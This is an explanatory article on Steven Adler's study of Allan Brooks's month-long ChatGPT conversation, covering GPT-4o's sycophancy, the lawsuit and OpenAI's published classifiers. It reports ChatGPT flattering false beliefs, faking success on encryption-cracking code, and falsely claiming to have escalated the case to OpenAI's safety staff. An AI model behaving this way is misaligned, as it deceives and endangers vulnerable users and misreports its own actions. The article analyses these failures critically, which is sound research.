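# Steven Adler's analysis of Allan Brooks's ChatGPT conversation

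## The conversation of May 2025 and how Adler came to study it

On 2 October 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published a study of one very long conversation between ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks. Over three weeks in May of that year, Brooks came to believe, wrongly, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. Journalists call cases like his "AI psychosis" or "chatbot psychosis", which are press terms, not diagnoses, for delusions that form or worsen while someone uses a chatbot. A more exact name for what happened to Brooks is a "delusional spiral", meaning a long conversation in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together, with each turn reinforcing it.

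The case is unusually well documented because Brooks kept the full record of the conversation and shared it. The New York Times told his story in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted that report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Milton (2026) added dates and many of the messages in *Man vs. Machine*, a long article for Toronto Life magazine.

### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

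Brooks was 47, a divorced father of three living in Cobourg, Ontario. He had no history of mental illness and had not finished high school. He had used chatbots for a couple of years for recipes, work emails and advice during his divorce. On 6 May, after watching a video about the digits of pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved to physics. Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed "like a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT replied that this was "incredibly insightful".

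Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, called that reply the turning point. ChatGPT's answers, mostly straightforward and accurate until then, became full of flattery. By Milton's count, only 36 messages separated the question about pi from ChatGPT telling Brooks "You've just pierced the veil".

Brooks's idea was that numbers might change over time and take on new properties. ChatGPT developed this into a "framework" and named it chronoarithmics, which it spelled in several ways. Five days into the conversation, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, because his friends had long joked that he would get rich one day and hire a British butler by that name.

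Brooks and ChatGPT first tried the theory on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items for a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is as high as possible. ChatGPT wrote the code, and Brooks, who had no training in computer science, ran it without knowing what it did. ChatGPT then proposed cryptography. According to the Times report in DT Next, it began by writing real programs to crack encryption, and when these made little progress, it claimed success anyway. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, looked at the material for the newspaper and found that it blurred precise technical terms with informal senses of the same words. He added that a language model asked for code to verify a claim will often "just cheat". Brooks couldn't have known that the success was false from the replies, which were long, orderly and full of symbols.

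Broken encryption would be an emergency, and ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the authorities. On 15 May he sent messages that ChatGPT had drafted to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. At its suggestion, he also added a line to his LinkedIn profile saying he was an independent researcher. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that everyone else's silence was a sign of how serious the findings were. On 17 May it wrote that surveillance of him by a national security agency "is now probable", and he started checking through the curtains before he left the house.

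More inventions followed: a levitation machine, a force-field vest, a decoded radio message from deep space. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping badly and neglecting his job. When his older brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT produced a long reply with a section on why Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur. Brooks also got encouragement from four old friends, who were enthusiastic about the screenshots he had sent them. One of them, Louis, told the Times that he had been a little jealous.

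Brooks kept doubting throughout. The Times counted more than 50 times that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and each time it told him the discovery was real. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy" and listed great minds without formal degrees. On 13 May, in an exchange that Milton quotes, he asked whether it was "stuck in some role-playing loop". It replied, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." Small print under every conversation warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Brooks took this warning more seriously than most users do, but he mostly checked ChatGPT's claims by asking ChatGPT.

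Brooks did consult one other chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped end his belief on the second attempt. He first described the theory to Gemini in leading terms, and it answered that if chronoarithmics worked he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a framework was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the theory was fiction. He then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, which it falsely claimed to have done. In November he sued the company, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

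The conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days and included more than 5,000 exchanges, according to the Times. Milton counts 19 days, from 6 to 24 May. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Taken at face value, these figures imply an average of about 14 hours a day and at least eleven words from ChatGPT for every word from Brooks.

### GPT-4o and the update that OpenAI withdrew

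In those weeks ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in the spring of 2024. The model's best-known fault was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training, which shifts a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate flattery highly. "It's quite easy to go too far in that direction", Toner told the Times.

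In late April 2025, only weeks before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that they complained in public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the model "glazes too much", and within days the company withdrew the update and restored what it called an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Part of the trouble may have been in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Fortune (2025) described a comparison by a user who posts as Pliny, who said that the prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe" under the update, and an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" after the withdrawal. But changing the prompt does not undo the training, and according to Fortune, the problem probably went deeper than the prompt.

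Brooks asked about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had announced the withdrawal of the bad update, so the update can't explain what happened to him. The flattery in his transcript came from the version that the company had restored as the balanced one. OpenAI released a less sycophantic model, GPT-5, that August, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*.

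### Why a long conversation can feed on itself

Sycophancy explains a flattering answer. To explain three weeks of them one has to look at how a language model produces a reply. It predicts, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, given the text that is already there. The text already there includes the user's messages and also the model's own earlier replies. Suppose an early reply calls a vague idea revolutionary. From then on the model is continuing a document in which the idea is revolutionary, and a sudden "this is nonsense" is an unlikely continuation of such a document. The next reply therefore agrees as well, and adds one more page of agreement for the reply after it. In Brooks's case more than nine-tenths of the accumulated words were ChatGPT's own. (A model can take in only a limited stretch of text at once, so it never had the whole million words before it, but any recent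 stretch would have had much the same character.)

Toner calls chatbots "improv machines", after actors who accept whatever the scene has established and build on it. In her reading, the story by then was about an earth-shattering discovery, and advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would have spoiled the scene. Stanford researchers describe the same pattern in other people's conversations. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their work, a person offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms it, and the conversation escalates because the model doesn't push back as a friend or therapist would.

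Starting a new chat would normally clear the accumulated text. But in early 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, on by default, that carries information from one chat to the next. (The Times dates this feature to February, Milton to April.) Toner pointed out that a new chat was therefore no longer a completely fresh start.

The Times tested whether other models would have done better. Its reporters gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, and had them write the next reply. Wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. This is decent evidence that the preceding text strongly influences a model's replies, since even a short excerpt was enough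 to get similar responses from two other companies' models. But the test was informal, and the reporters chose the excerpts.

The newspaper similarly explained Gemini's verdict of 24 May by saying that Gemini received the whole fantastic scenario in a first message, without the slow build-up. If Milton's account is right, this can't be the full explanation, because Gemini hadn't been through the build-up at the first attempt either, and its reply still mentioned Einstein. By 24 May, Brooks had changed his question from how great the discovery would be to how likely it was to be false.

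The drift is not inevitable, either. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later experiment in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London posed as an invented user with signs of psychosis in conversations with several chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not.

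Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who also read parts of the transcript, speculated that the cliffhangers and constant urgency could result from OpenAI tuning ChatGPT to keep people engaged. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at the company, told the Times that OpenAI optimises for retention, meaning that users come back regularly, rather than for long sessions. The transcript can't settle this because it contains nothing about OpenAI's aims in training the model.

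### What one case can show about cause

The Times found Brooks through what he had posted on Reddit about his experience. He sent the newspaper his entire ChatGPT history. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search excerpts by theme and summarise each day's conversation, and wrote code to check the statistics. They also sent parts to outside experts and to OpenAI. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time.

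The experts disagreed about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the conversation and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features": sleeplessness, missed meals and racing ideas. She thought it significant that he was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks answered that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan had not examined Brooks, and the therapist met him only after the crisis, so neither was well placed to correct the other.

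This disagreement is part of a wider one over whether chatbots cause delusions or only worsen an illness that was already developing. Brooks had no psychiatric history, so his is an obvious case to cite as evidence that chatbots can be the cause. But the researchers whom Columbia Magazine reports on see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can produce psychosis, and they suspect that the known cases involve people already close to serious mental illness. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who has treated such patients, takes a similar view in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* and speaks of "A.I.-aided psychosis". Their suspicion is very hard to refute, because a clean history doesn't exclude a hidden vulnerability and the breakdown itself can always be read as proof of one. Researchers whose work Managed Healthcare Executive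 (2025) covers concede that nobody can yet tell which of the reported people had prior risk factors. Part of the disagreement may also be about terminology. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, notes in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the reported cases show delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis. If so, a chatbot might lead a healthy person into a wild false belief without making him psychotic, and Brooks's therapist and the sceptical researchers could both be right.

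OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, according to Michigan Public. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, but the figure doesn't separate those whom the chatbot may have harmed from those who were ill anyway and happened to use it. Brooks's transcript records exactly what ChatGPT wrote and when, but it can't show what would have happened to him if ChatGPT had given a dull answer to his question about pi.

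### Adler and the transcript

Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, where he led safety-related research projects and products. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure in January 2025, warning that AI companies were racing ahead without robust ways to keep their systems safe. He now writes a newsletter called Clear-Eyed AI.

Adler read about Brooks in the press and decided to study the chats in full, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks gave him the transcript and his permission, and Adler went through more than a million words of it. He asked what happened in Brooks's case and what AI companies could improve, according to *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reproduces long extracts from his study. These questions concern a product and the company that runs it, and can be answered without deciding whether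 ChatGPT made Brooks ill. Adler had an advantage over the Times's experts on them because he knew from working at OpenAI what ChatGPT could do and which safety tools the company had built.

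## ChatGPT's false claims to have alerted OpenAI, and the support Brooks received

After ChatGPT admitted that chronoarithmics was fiction, Brooks wanted OpenAI to know what its product had done. He asked ChatGPT to report itself and also wrote to OpenAI's customer support. ChatGPT falsely told him several times that his case was with OpenAI's safety staff. Customer support could have forwarded the case to them but, by Adler's account, did not.

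Much of the wording comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI. His lawyers chose the passages to win the case, but the wording matches Adler's where both quote the same messages.

### What ChatGPT told Brooks

When Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT first defended the theory, then abandoned it completely. It wrote that the conversation had become a feedback loop, "and I didn't break it when I should have". It listed what he had put into the project, including his time, trust and "LinkedIn identity". Late on 24 May it recounted his three weeks, with the skipped meals and the calls to security agencies, and called the result trauma.

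The same process that produced ChatGPT's flattery also produced this apparently honest reckoning. When the conversation turned from a discovery to a betrayal, ChatGPT expressed remorse as fluently as it had given praise. Its claim that it had been responding to "logic, pattern, and structure" deserves no more trust than its earlier assurance that it wasn't role-playing.

Over several exchanges, Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another chat, it wrote that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered the flag manually. When Brooks told it to prove that it was reporting itself, ChatGPT thanked him for asking and described several critical flags, a full log of the conversation and a "high-severity incident"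 with headings such as psychological harm and "false technical validation". It also said that OpenAI's safety and moderation teams would review the session manually.

ChatGPT gave Brooks a promise, then a mechanism, then a file with headings. None of this detail was evidence, because it all came from the system whose claims he was trying to check. His earlier demands for proof that the encryption work was real had also brought only more detail from ChatGPT.

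### A report it could not file and flags it could not see

ChatGPT falsely claimed to have filed a report itself. Nolan reported that Adler asked OpenAI about this, and the company confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks's lawyers describe the company's answer slightly differently, saying that users cannot trigger a human review through ChatGPT. On either version, nothing Brooks or ChatGPT wrote in the chat could have sent his case to a person.

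ChatGPT also claimed that automatic flags had been raised, and both versions of OpenAI's answer leave open whether this was true. AI companies run automated checks on conversations, and one may well have flagged some of Brooks's messages. Nolan writes that none of what ChatGPT told him was true, but the answer she reports does not support so broad a claim. It is safer to say that ChatGPT had no way of knowing whether any flag existed, and that if one did, ChatGPT was right by luck.

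A language model by itself only produces text. To act outside the chat, it needs a tool, which is a connection that the company builds between the model and another program. With a search tool, the model writes a request in a set format, a separate program runs the search, and the results are added to the text from which the model continues. With a reporting tool, the model would write a request, a program would open a case at OpenAI, and a confirmation would come back. ChatGPT had no such tool, so its statement about escalating the conversation had no effect. Its knowledge of OpenAI's systems was limited in the same way, because automated checks run outside the chat and their results reach a model only if the company adds them to its text.

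The model could draw on the conversation so far and the habits it had acquired in training. When an upset customer demands that a company take his complaint seriously, the text that follows is likely to be an assurance that it has. Training text presumably includes many customer-service replies and incident reports, which would explain the official tone. Sycophancy also makes such an assurance more likely, because Brooks would have hated the true answer, which was that ChatGPT couldn't report anything and had no information about whether anyone would ever read the chat.

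Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes sycophancy as potentially toxic when combined with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact. That warning is about delusions, but the same combination affected Brooks after he had stopped believing in the mathematics, when ChatGPT falsely told him that help was on its way.

Adler understood these systems, but he told Nolan that ChatGPT was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether it had gained the ability to report itself and he was mistaken. His doubt was reasonable, since he had left OpenAI months before the conversation and a company can give its chatbot a new tool at any time. Neither he nor Brooks could have settled the question from the chat alone, so Adler went to OpenAI.

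### Whether ChatGPT lied

Nolan and Brooks's lawyers both say the bot was lying, and Adler spoke of ChatGPT "pretending to self-report". Lying usually means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o had any belief about its reporting abilities when it wrote those replies, or any purpose in misstating them.

There is still some justification for the harsher word. ChatGPT's statements were specific, and it repeated them when directly challenged by Brooks, who was complaining that its false assurances had hurt him. One could test whether ignorance explains the statements by having a calm user ask the same model, in a new chat, whether it could file reports with OpenAI. If it answered no, the correct information was available to it, and ignorance would be a poor explanation for what it told Brooks. This still wouldn't prove an intention to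 deceive, and the test is hard to run now that GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's researchers treat a model's intent as something to investigate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of a later model, GPT-5 Thinking, to add a "confession", a self-report on how well it had followed its instructions. The confessions were very likely to be accurate, and the researchers attributed the errors in them mostly to "honest confusion" rather than an intention to mislead. Because this model was specially trained to be candid, the results are weak evidence about GPT-4o, which had no such training in May 2025.

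Even "confusion" may be too generous a word for ChatGPT's behavior, since a confused speaker is at least trying to get the facts right. A better description of the mechanism is that ChatGPT produced a suitable reply, and whether it was true had little effect on the output. "False claim" describes the result without assuming anything about the model's mind. The difference between these descriptions matters little for a user in Brooks's position. He had a detailed assurance that people at OpenAI would review his case, and someone who believes that has less reason to look for help elsewhere.

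### Brooks's messages to OpenAI

Brooks emailed OpenAI's support desk to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", according to Tech Justice Law Project's complaint. He described a severe psychological impact, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not be as lucky as he was in getting away. According to Nolan, he also included excerpts from the conversation. He first received automated replies and had to send several emails before a person answered.

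Adler judged the replies largely generic or misdirected. Some advised Brooks on personalization settings, which adjust how ChatGPT behaves, even though he was reporting that the chatbot had led him into a three-week delusion. Adler also found that support had not passed the case to Trust and Safety, the team that ChatGPT had claimed to be alerting.

One reply doesn't fit this picture. In a message that the lawyers quote, a support agent told Brooks that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards. Nolan writes that the support teams failed to grasp how serious the situation was, but whoever wrote that message described it as serious. If Adler is right about Trust and Safety, support recognised a safety failure in writing and still didn't send it to the people responsible for safety, which is worse than not noticing. However,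 emails to a customer don't usually record what staff pass to each other, so Adler's finding is firmer on what OpenAI told Brooks than on what happened inside the company.

Adler told Nolan that people accept that AI makes mistakes but hope that humans are watching and catching the worst cases. Brooks has complained that they weren't, and so has Paul Hebert, the founder of the AI Recovery Collective, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 6 May 2026. Hebert alleges that the company did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent it in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*.

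When Fortune asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that Brooks's exchanges were with "an earlier version of ChatGPT". The spokesperson said the company had worked with mental health experts over the previous few months to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to the spokesperson, ChatGPT now directed users to professional help, encouraged breaks during long sessions, and had stronger safeguards on sensitive topics. The reply, as Nolan quotes it, doesn't mention the false reports or the support emails, or dispute Adler's account of either. The phrase "an earlier version" is also slightly misleading, since OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for another four months.

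Adler has warned elsewhere that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", as Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes him. By that standard, OpenAI's answer to Adler is more credible than its reply to Fortune, because the answer amounted to an admission that ChatGPT had misinformed a distressed customer, while the reply reflected positively on the company.

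### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI, two related companies and Sam Altman personally in Los Angeles Superior Court on 6 November 2025. His was one of seven suits over GPT-4o that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in California that day. Four came from families of people who had died by suicide, and three, including Brooks's, from people who say ChatGPT induced delusions in them.

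Brooks's complaint contains five claims, all unproven. Two are for strict liability, under which a manufacturer is responsible for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. One concerns GPT-4o's design and the other the lack of warnings. Two more allege negligence on the same points. The fifth invokes California's Unfair Competition Law and includes an argument that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The alleged facts include ChatGPT's false statements that it had alerted Trust and Safety, but none of the claims requires showing that ChatGPT meant to deceive Brooks.

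Brooks wants damages, his subscription fees back, and court orders that would require OpenAI, among other things, to display prominent warnings about psychological dependency, undergo quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and notify a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. He does not ask for a working way to report a chat to OpenAI's staff.

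The lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely on single prompts. They infer this from OpenAI's later document on the testing of GPT-5 but concede that the document only "suggests" it. If the allegation about single prompts is true, it would matter a good deal to Brooks's case, because a test with one question and one answer can't catch a fault that develops over thousands of messages.

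Other parts of the lawyers' argument are weaker. They reason that OpenAI could have stopped the conversation because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. But a growing delusion, unlike a request for a whole book, usually can't be recognised from a single message. They also treat ChatGPT's summary of Brooks's three weeks as an indication that OpenAI was aware of what he was going through. ChatGPT could have drawn that summary from what Brooks had typed, so it is not evidence of what any employee knew. Two pages later, they dismiss ChatGPT's statements about OpenAI's staff as made up.

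The complaint is also carelessly drafted. It calls the plaintiff "Allan Madden" in one place and says Brooks lost "her job and apartment" in another. These passages look like leftovers from one of the other suits, whose plaintiff is Hannah Madden. A footnote gives the wrong title for Adler's post and dates it to October 2024, seven months before the conversation. These errors don't affect the quoted messages, but they are a reason not to rely on the complaint alone for what Brooks lost.

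An OpenAI spokesperson called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said the company was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. The spokesperson also said OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Brooks told the magazine that companies like OpenAI avoid accountability "by pretending to self-regulate". His lawyers expect OpenAI to base its defence on ChatGPT's terms of use, which they say require arbitration and cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. They argue that those terms are void.

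On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, joined Brooks's suit with eleven others in a single coordinated proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the step and that the plaintiffs in two of the other suits opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the venue and halted all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to run them together. Until then the parties could not continue their disputes over the pleadings or file motions about discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The order did not rule on Brooks's allegations. If his case reaches full discovery, OpenAI's records may show whether any of his messages in May 2025 were automatically flagged.

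## What OpenAI's own classifiers found in the transcript

Adler ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on part of Brooks's transcript, and they flagged most of ChatGPT's messages there. Classifiers are automated tests that label a message as showing or not showing a defined behaviour. Adler did not need OpenAI's internal records to run them, because the company had already published them. OpenAI's researchers wrote them for a joint study with the MIT Media Lab, which *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 21 March 2025, less than seven weeks before Brooks asked about pi.

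### How the classifiers work

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked at how people use ChatGPT for emotional purposes and how they fare. The researchers ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and conducted a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days.

Each classifier is a question in plain English that a language model answers about a message. The model receives standard instructions to analyse the emotional content of a chatbot conversation, along with the label's name, the question and a snippet of the conversation. A tag marks the last message as the one to judge, and the earlier messages are only context. The model answers yes, no or unsure. For the label "Sentience", the question is "Does the assistant's message claim that it has sentience?" Some questions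 come with worked examples. Under "Expression of Desire", a chatbot saying it wants to help with your problem counts as a yes, and one saying it hopes you have a great day counts as a no.

The researchers wrote two sets of classifiers. EmoClassifiersV1 has 25. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The software runs the other twenty only if a relevant theme is present. These look for specific behaviours in the user's messages, the chatbot's messages or an exchange between them. This two-step process saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion.

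V1's questions are mainly about companionship, including pet names, relationship titles, requests for comfort and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. None of the questions printed in the paper is about whether the chatbot agrees with everything users say or tells them they are exceptional, which was the trouble in Brooks's case. EmoClassifiersV2 is larger, with 53 classifiers. Each has clarifying criteria, and some have alternative wordings, so researchers can put the same question several ways to get a more precise label. The researchers ran V2 only on the conversations from the trial, but they published the prompts for both sets online.

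Phang and colleagues checked each V1 classifier against a small set of internal example conversations and each V2 classifier against its own validation set, but they give no error rate when describing these checks. They say that the classifiers can mislabel messages, that performance depends on which language model does the labelling, and that the results are better suited to describing patterns of use than individual conversations. The labels correlated with users' survey answers, for instance about being upset if the model changed. This suggests that the classifiers pick up something real across thousands of people, but it does little to show whether any one label is right.

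The paper is more specific about long conversations. The researchers usually counted a conversation as flagged if a single message in it was flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in a hundred. A conversation of ten messages then has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and one as long as Brooks's is practically certain to have one. As a correction, the researchers propose asking how likely a flag would be in a conversation of standard length. If m of N labelled messages are flagged, and a standard conversation has K messages, the adjusted score is

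1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that K messages drawn at random include at least one flagged message. With two flags in 100 messages and a standard length of ten, the score falls from 1 to about 0.19.

### Adler's test

In Adler's sample of 200 messages from Brooks's conversation, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Neither label is among the V1 questions in the paper, so both presumably come from V2.

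The bias towards flagging long conversations doesn't explain these results, because Adler reports the share of messages flagged, which doesn't rise just because a conversation is long. Correcting for the bias by sampling messages at random would also change almost nothing. If 85 of 100 messages are flagged, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include a flagged one.

How well the percentages represent the whole three weeks depends on how the messages were chosen. If Adler drew them at random and all 200 were ChatGPT's, the margin of error on the 85% is about five percentage points either way. If half were Brooks's, it is about seven. Neither margin matters much. But if the sample came from the most intense days, it would not represent the others, whatever its margin of error. A very uneven conversation is unlikely, since the Times describes flattery from the first evening until nearly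 the end.

### One message under two labels

On the first night, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it replied "not even remotely crazy". To label this reply, for example, the software would put Brooks's question and the messages before it into the template as context, mark the reply as the message to judge, and query the labelling model about one behaviour at a time.

ChatGPT compared Brooks with famous geniuses in the same message, so a competent model should easily classify the reply as affirming the user's uniqueness.

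The "unwavering agreement" label is harder to apply. When Brooks suggested he might be deluded, ChatGPT told him he was wrong. Taken literally, that reply disagrees with Brooks and agrees only with the theory he was starting to doubt. The label's name doesn't make clear which of these counts, so a labelling model could decide either way unless the clarifying criteria cover the case. ChatGPT's answers to Brooks's many requests for a reality check probably did more harm than its ordinary praise, and a classifier that took "agreement" literally might miss some of them.

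The general rules in the V1 template could also cause labelling errors. Under one rule, the model should answer no if a message has no emotional content, so a page of false mathematics might not be flagged. Under another, it should disregard the story itself when a user asks for help with writing fiction. Brooks wasn't writing fiction, but a labelling model might mistake a short snippet about the levitation machine or the force-field vest for fiction. These errors would lower the percentages, while counting ordinary politeness as affirmation would raise them. Without human labels for the same 200 messages, we can't tell which effect was larger.

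### The missing comparison

Even if every label was correct, Adler's percentages show only that the published tools flag this conversation heavily. He gives no comparison figures for ordinary conversations, which is a serious gap because GPT-4o has a reputation for sycophancy. If the classifiers found unwavering agreement in 5% of GPT-4o's messages to ordinary users, the rate in Brooks's conversation would be 17 times as high, but if they found it in 80%, his conversation would be close to typical.

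Anyone who has read the transcript knows that ChatGPT flattered Brooks, so the classifiers' agreement is modest evidence that they work, even without a comparison to other conversations. To conclude that OpenAI could have used them to single Brooks out among hundreds of millions of users, one needs to know how often they flag ordinary conversations, and that rate has to be low.

A high rate of flags in ordinary conversations wouldn't excuse OpenAI, because the company could have used its own tools to learn that ChatGPT was agreeing with nearly everyone nearly all the time. The remedy would then be to fix the model rather than have staff follow up with individual users.

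The trial's 31,857 conversations are close to a comparison set. Phang and colleagues applied V2 to them and charted how often each classifier was triggered, but they counted conversations with at least one flag, whereas Adler counted messages. The participants' daily task also took only about five minutes, and many were discussing assigned subjects. A better test would label a few hundred GPT-4o messages from other people's long conversations, using the same prompts and labelling model as Adler. Some of those people should be discussing their own ideas, because a chatbot has little to agree with when someone asks for a recipe.

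### Nineteen other users

Jared Moore, the Stanford computer scientist who had read parts of the transcript for the Times, later led a much larger study of the same kind, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

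The researchers read logs and listed 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the researchers required a 9 for the codes on self-harm and violence and a few others.

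Their checks are much better documented than OpenAI's. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had marked as matches and ten random ones, 560 in all, and three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority, and 0.613 among the humans. The model therefore agreed with the majority almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, though the humans often disagreed.

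The model did poorly on some codes despite these averages. One code covers a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, for example by claiming actions it can't have taken, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had alerted OpenAI. On this code the model's agreement with humans was only 0.08, barely better than chance. Two of the researchers also reread all 133 messages that the model had marked, under the stricter threshold, as expressing violent thoughts, and they confirmed only 82.

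The results still describe conversations a lot like Brooks's. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5%. Sycophancy appears in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to one passage and more than 70% according to another, perhaps because one figure pools all messages and the other averages over participants. A broad definition of sycophancy inflates both totals a little. It includes "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show that it has understood, as good therapists also do. Reflective summary made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

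Moore and colleagues' code for grand significance is the closest match to Adler's label for uniqueness, and its rate is less than half of his. Brooks may have received more flattery than most, but the gap could equally come from different questions, labelling models and thresholds, or from Moore and colleagues labelling entire logs, including the dull stretches. Adler's exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

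The study doesn't supply the missing comparison either, because it has no control group and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They warn that their codes describe what happened to these 19 people and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from others. They recommend the tool for broad statistics or for picking out messages for a human to check.

It is unclear whether Brooks is one of the 19 participants. The researchers thank him by name for helping to connect them with participants, some of whom had already appeared in the press. Nine of the 19 logs involve pseudoscientific theories, and two involve an urge to warn the authorities or other institutions, both of which fit him. But the researchers removed identifying details, and he could have helped to recruit others without contributing his own logs. If his logs are included, the study partly re-examines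 the same case, so it is not fully independent support for Adler's findings.

### Whether OpenAI was running the classifiers

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The technology news site TechCrunch reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running classifiers on the conversation at the time. The statements conflict only if Adler meant that OpenAI had such a signal in May 2025. He may have meant that the company had a tool that could have produced one but had never connected it to anything.

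Adler ran the classifiers himself after the conversation, so his results show what the classifiers return on the transcript, but not whether anyone at OpenAI used them.

Phang and colleagues' account of their own work also favours the weaker claim. Their analysis of everyday ChatGPT use covered only conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, where people speak to the chatbot. Brooks typed, so the analysis would have excluded him even if it had still been running in May. They used V2, the likely source of Adler's two labels, only on the trial. To protect privacy, they also stored only the labels and did not let people read the conversations, so a flag in the study would not have led anyone to open a user's chat and help him.

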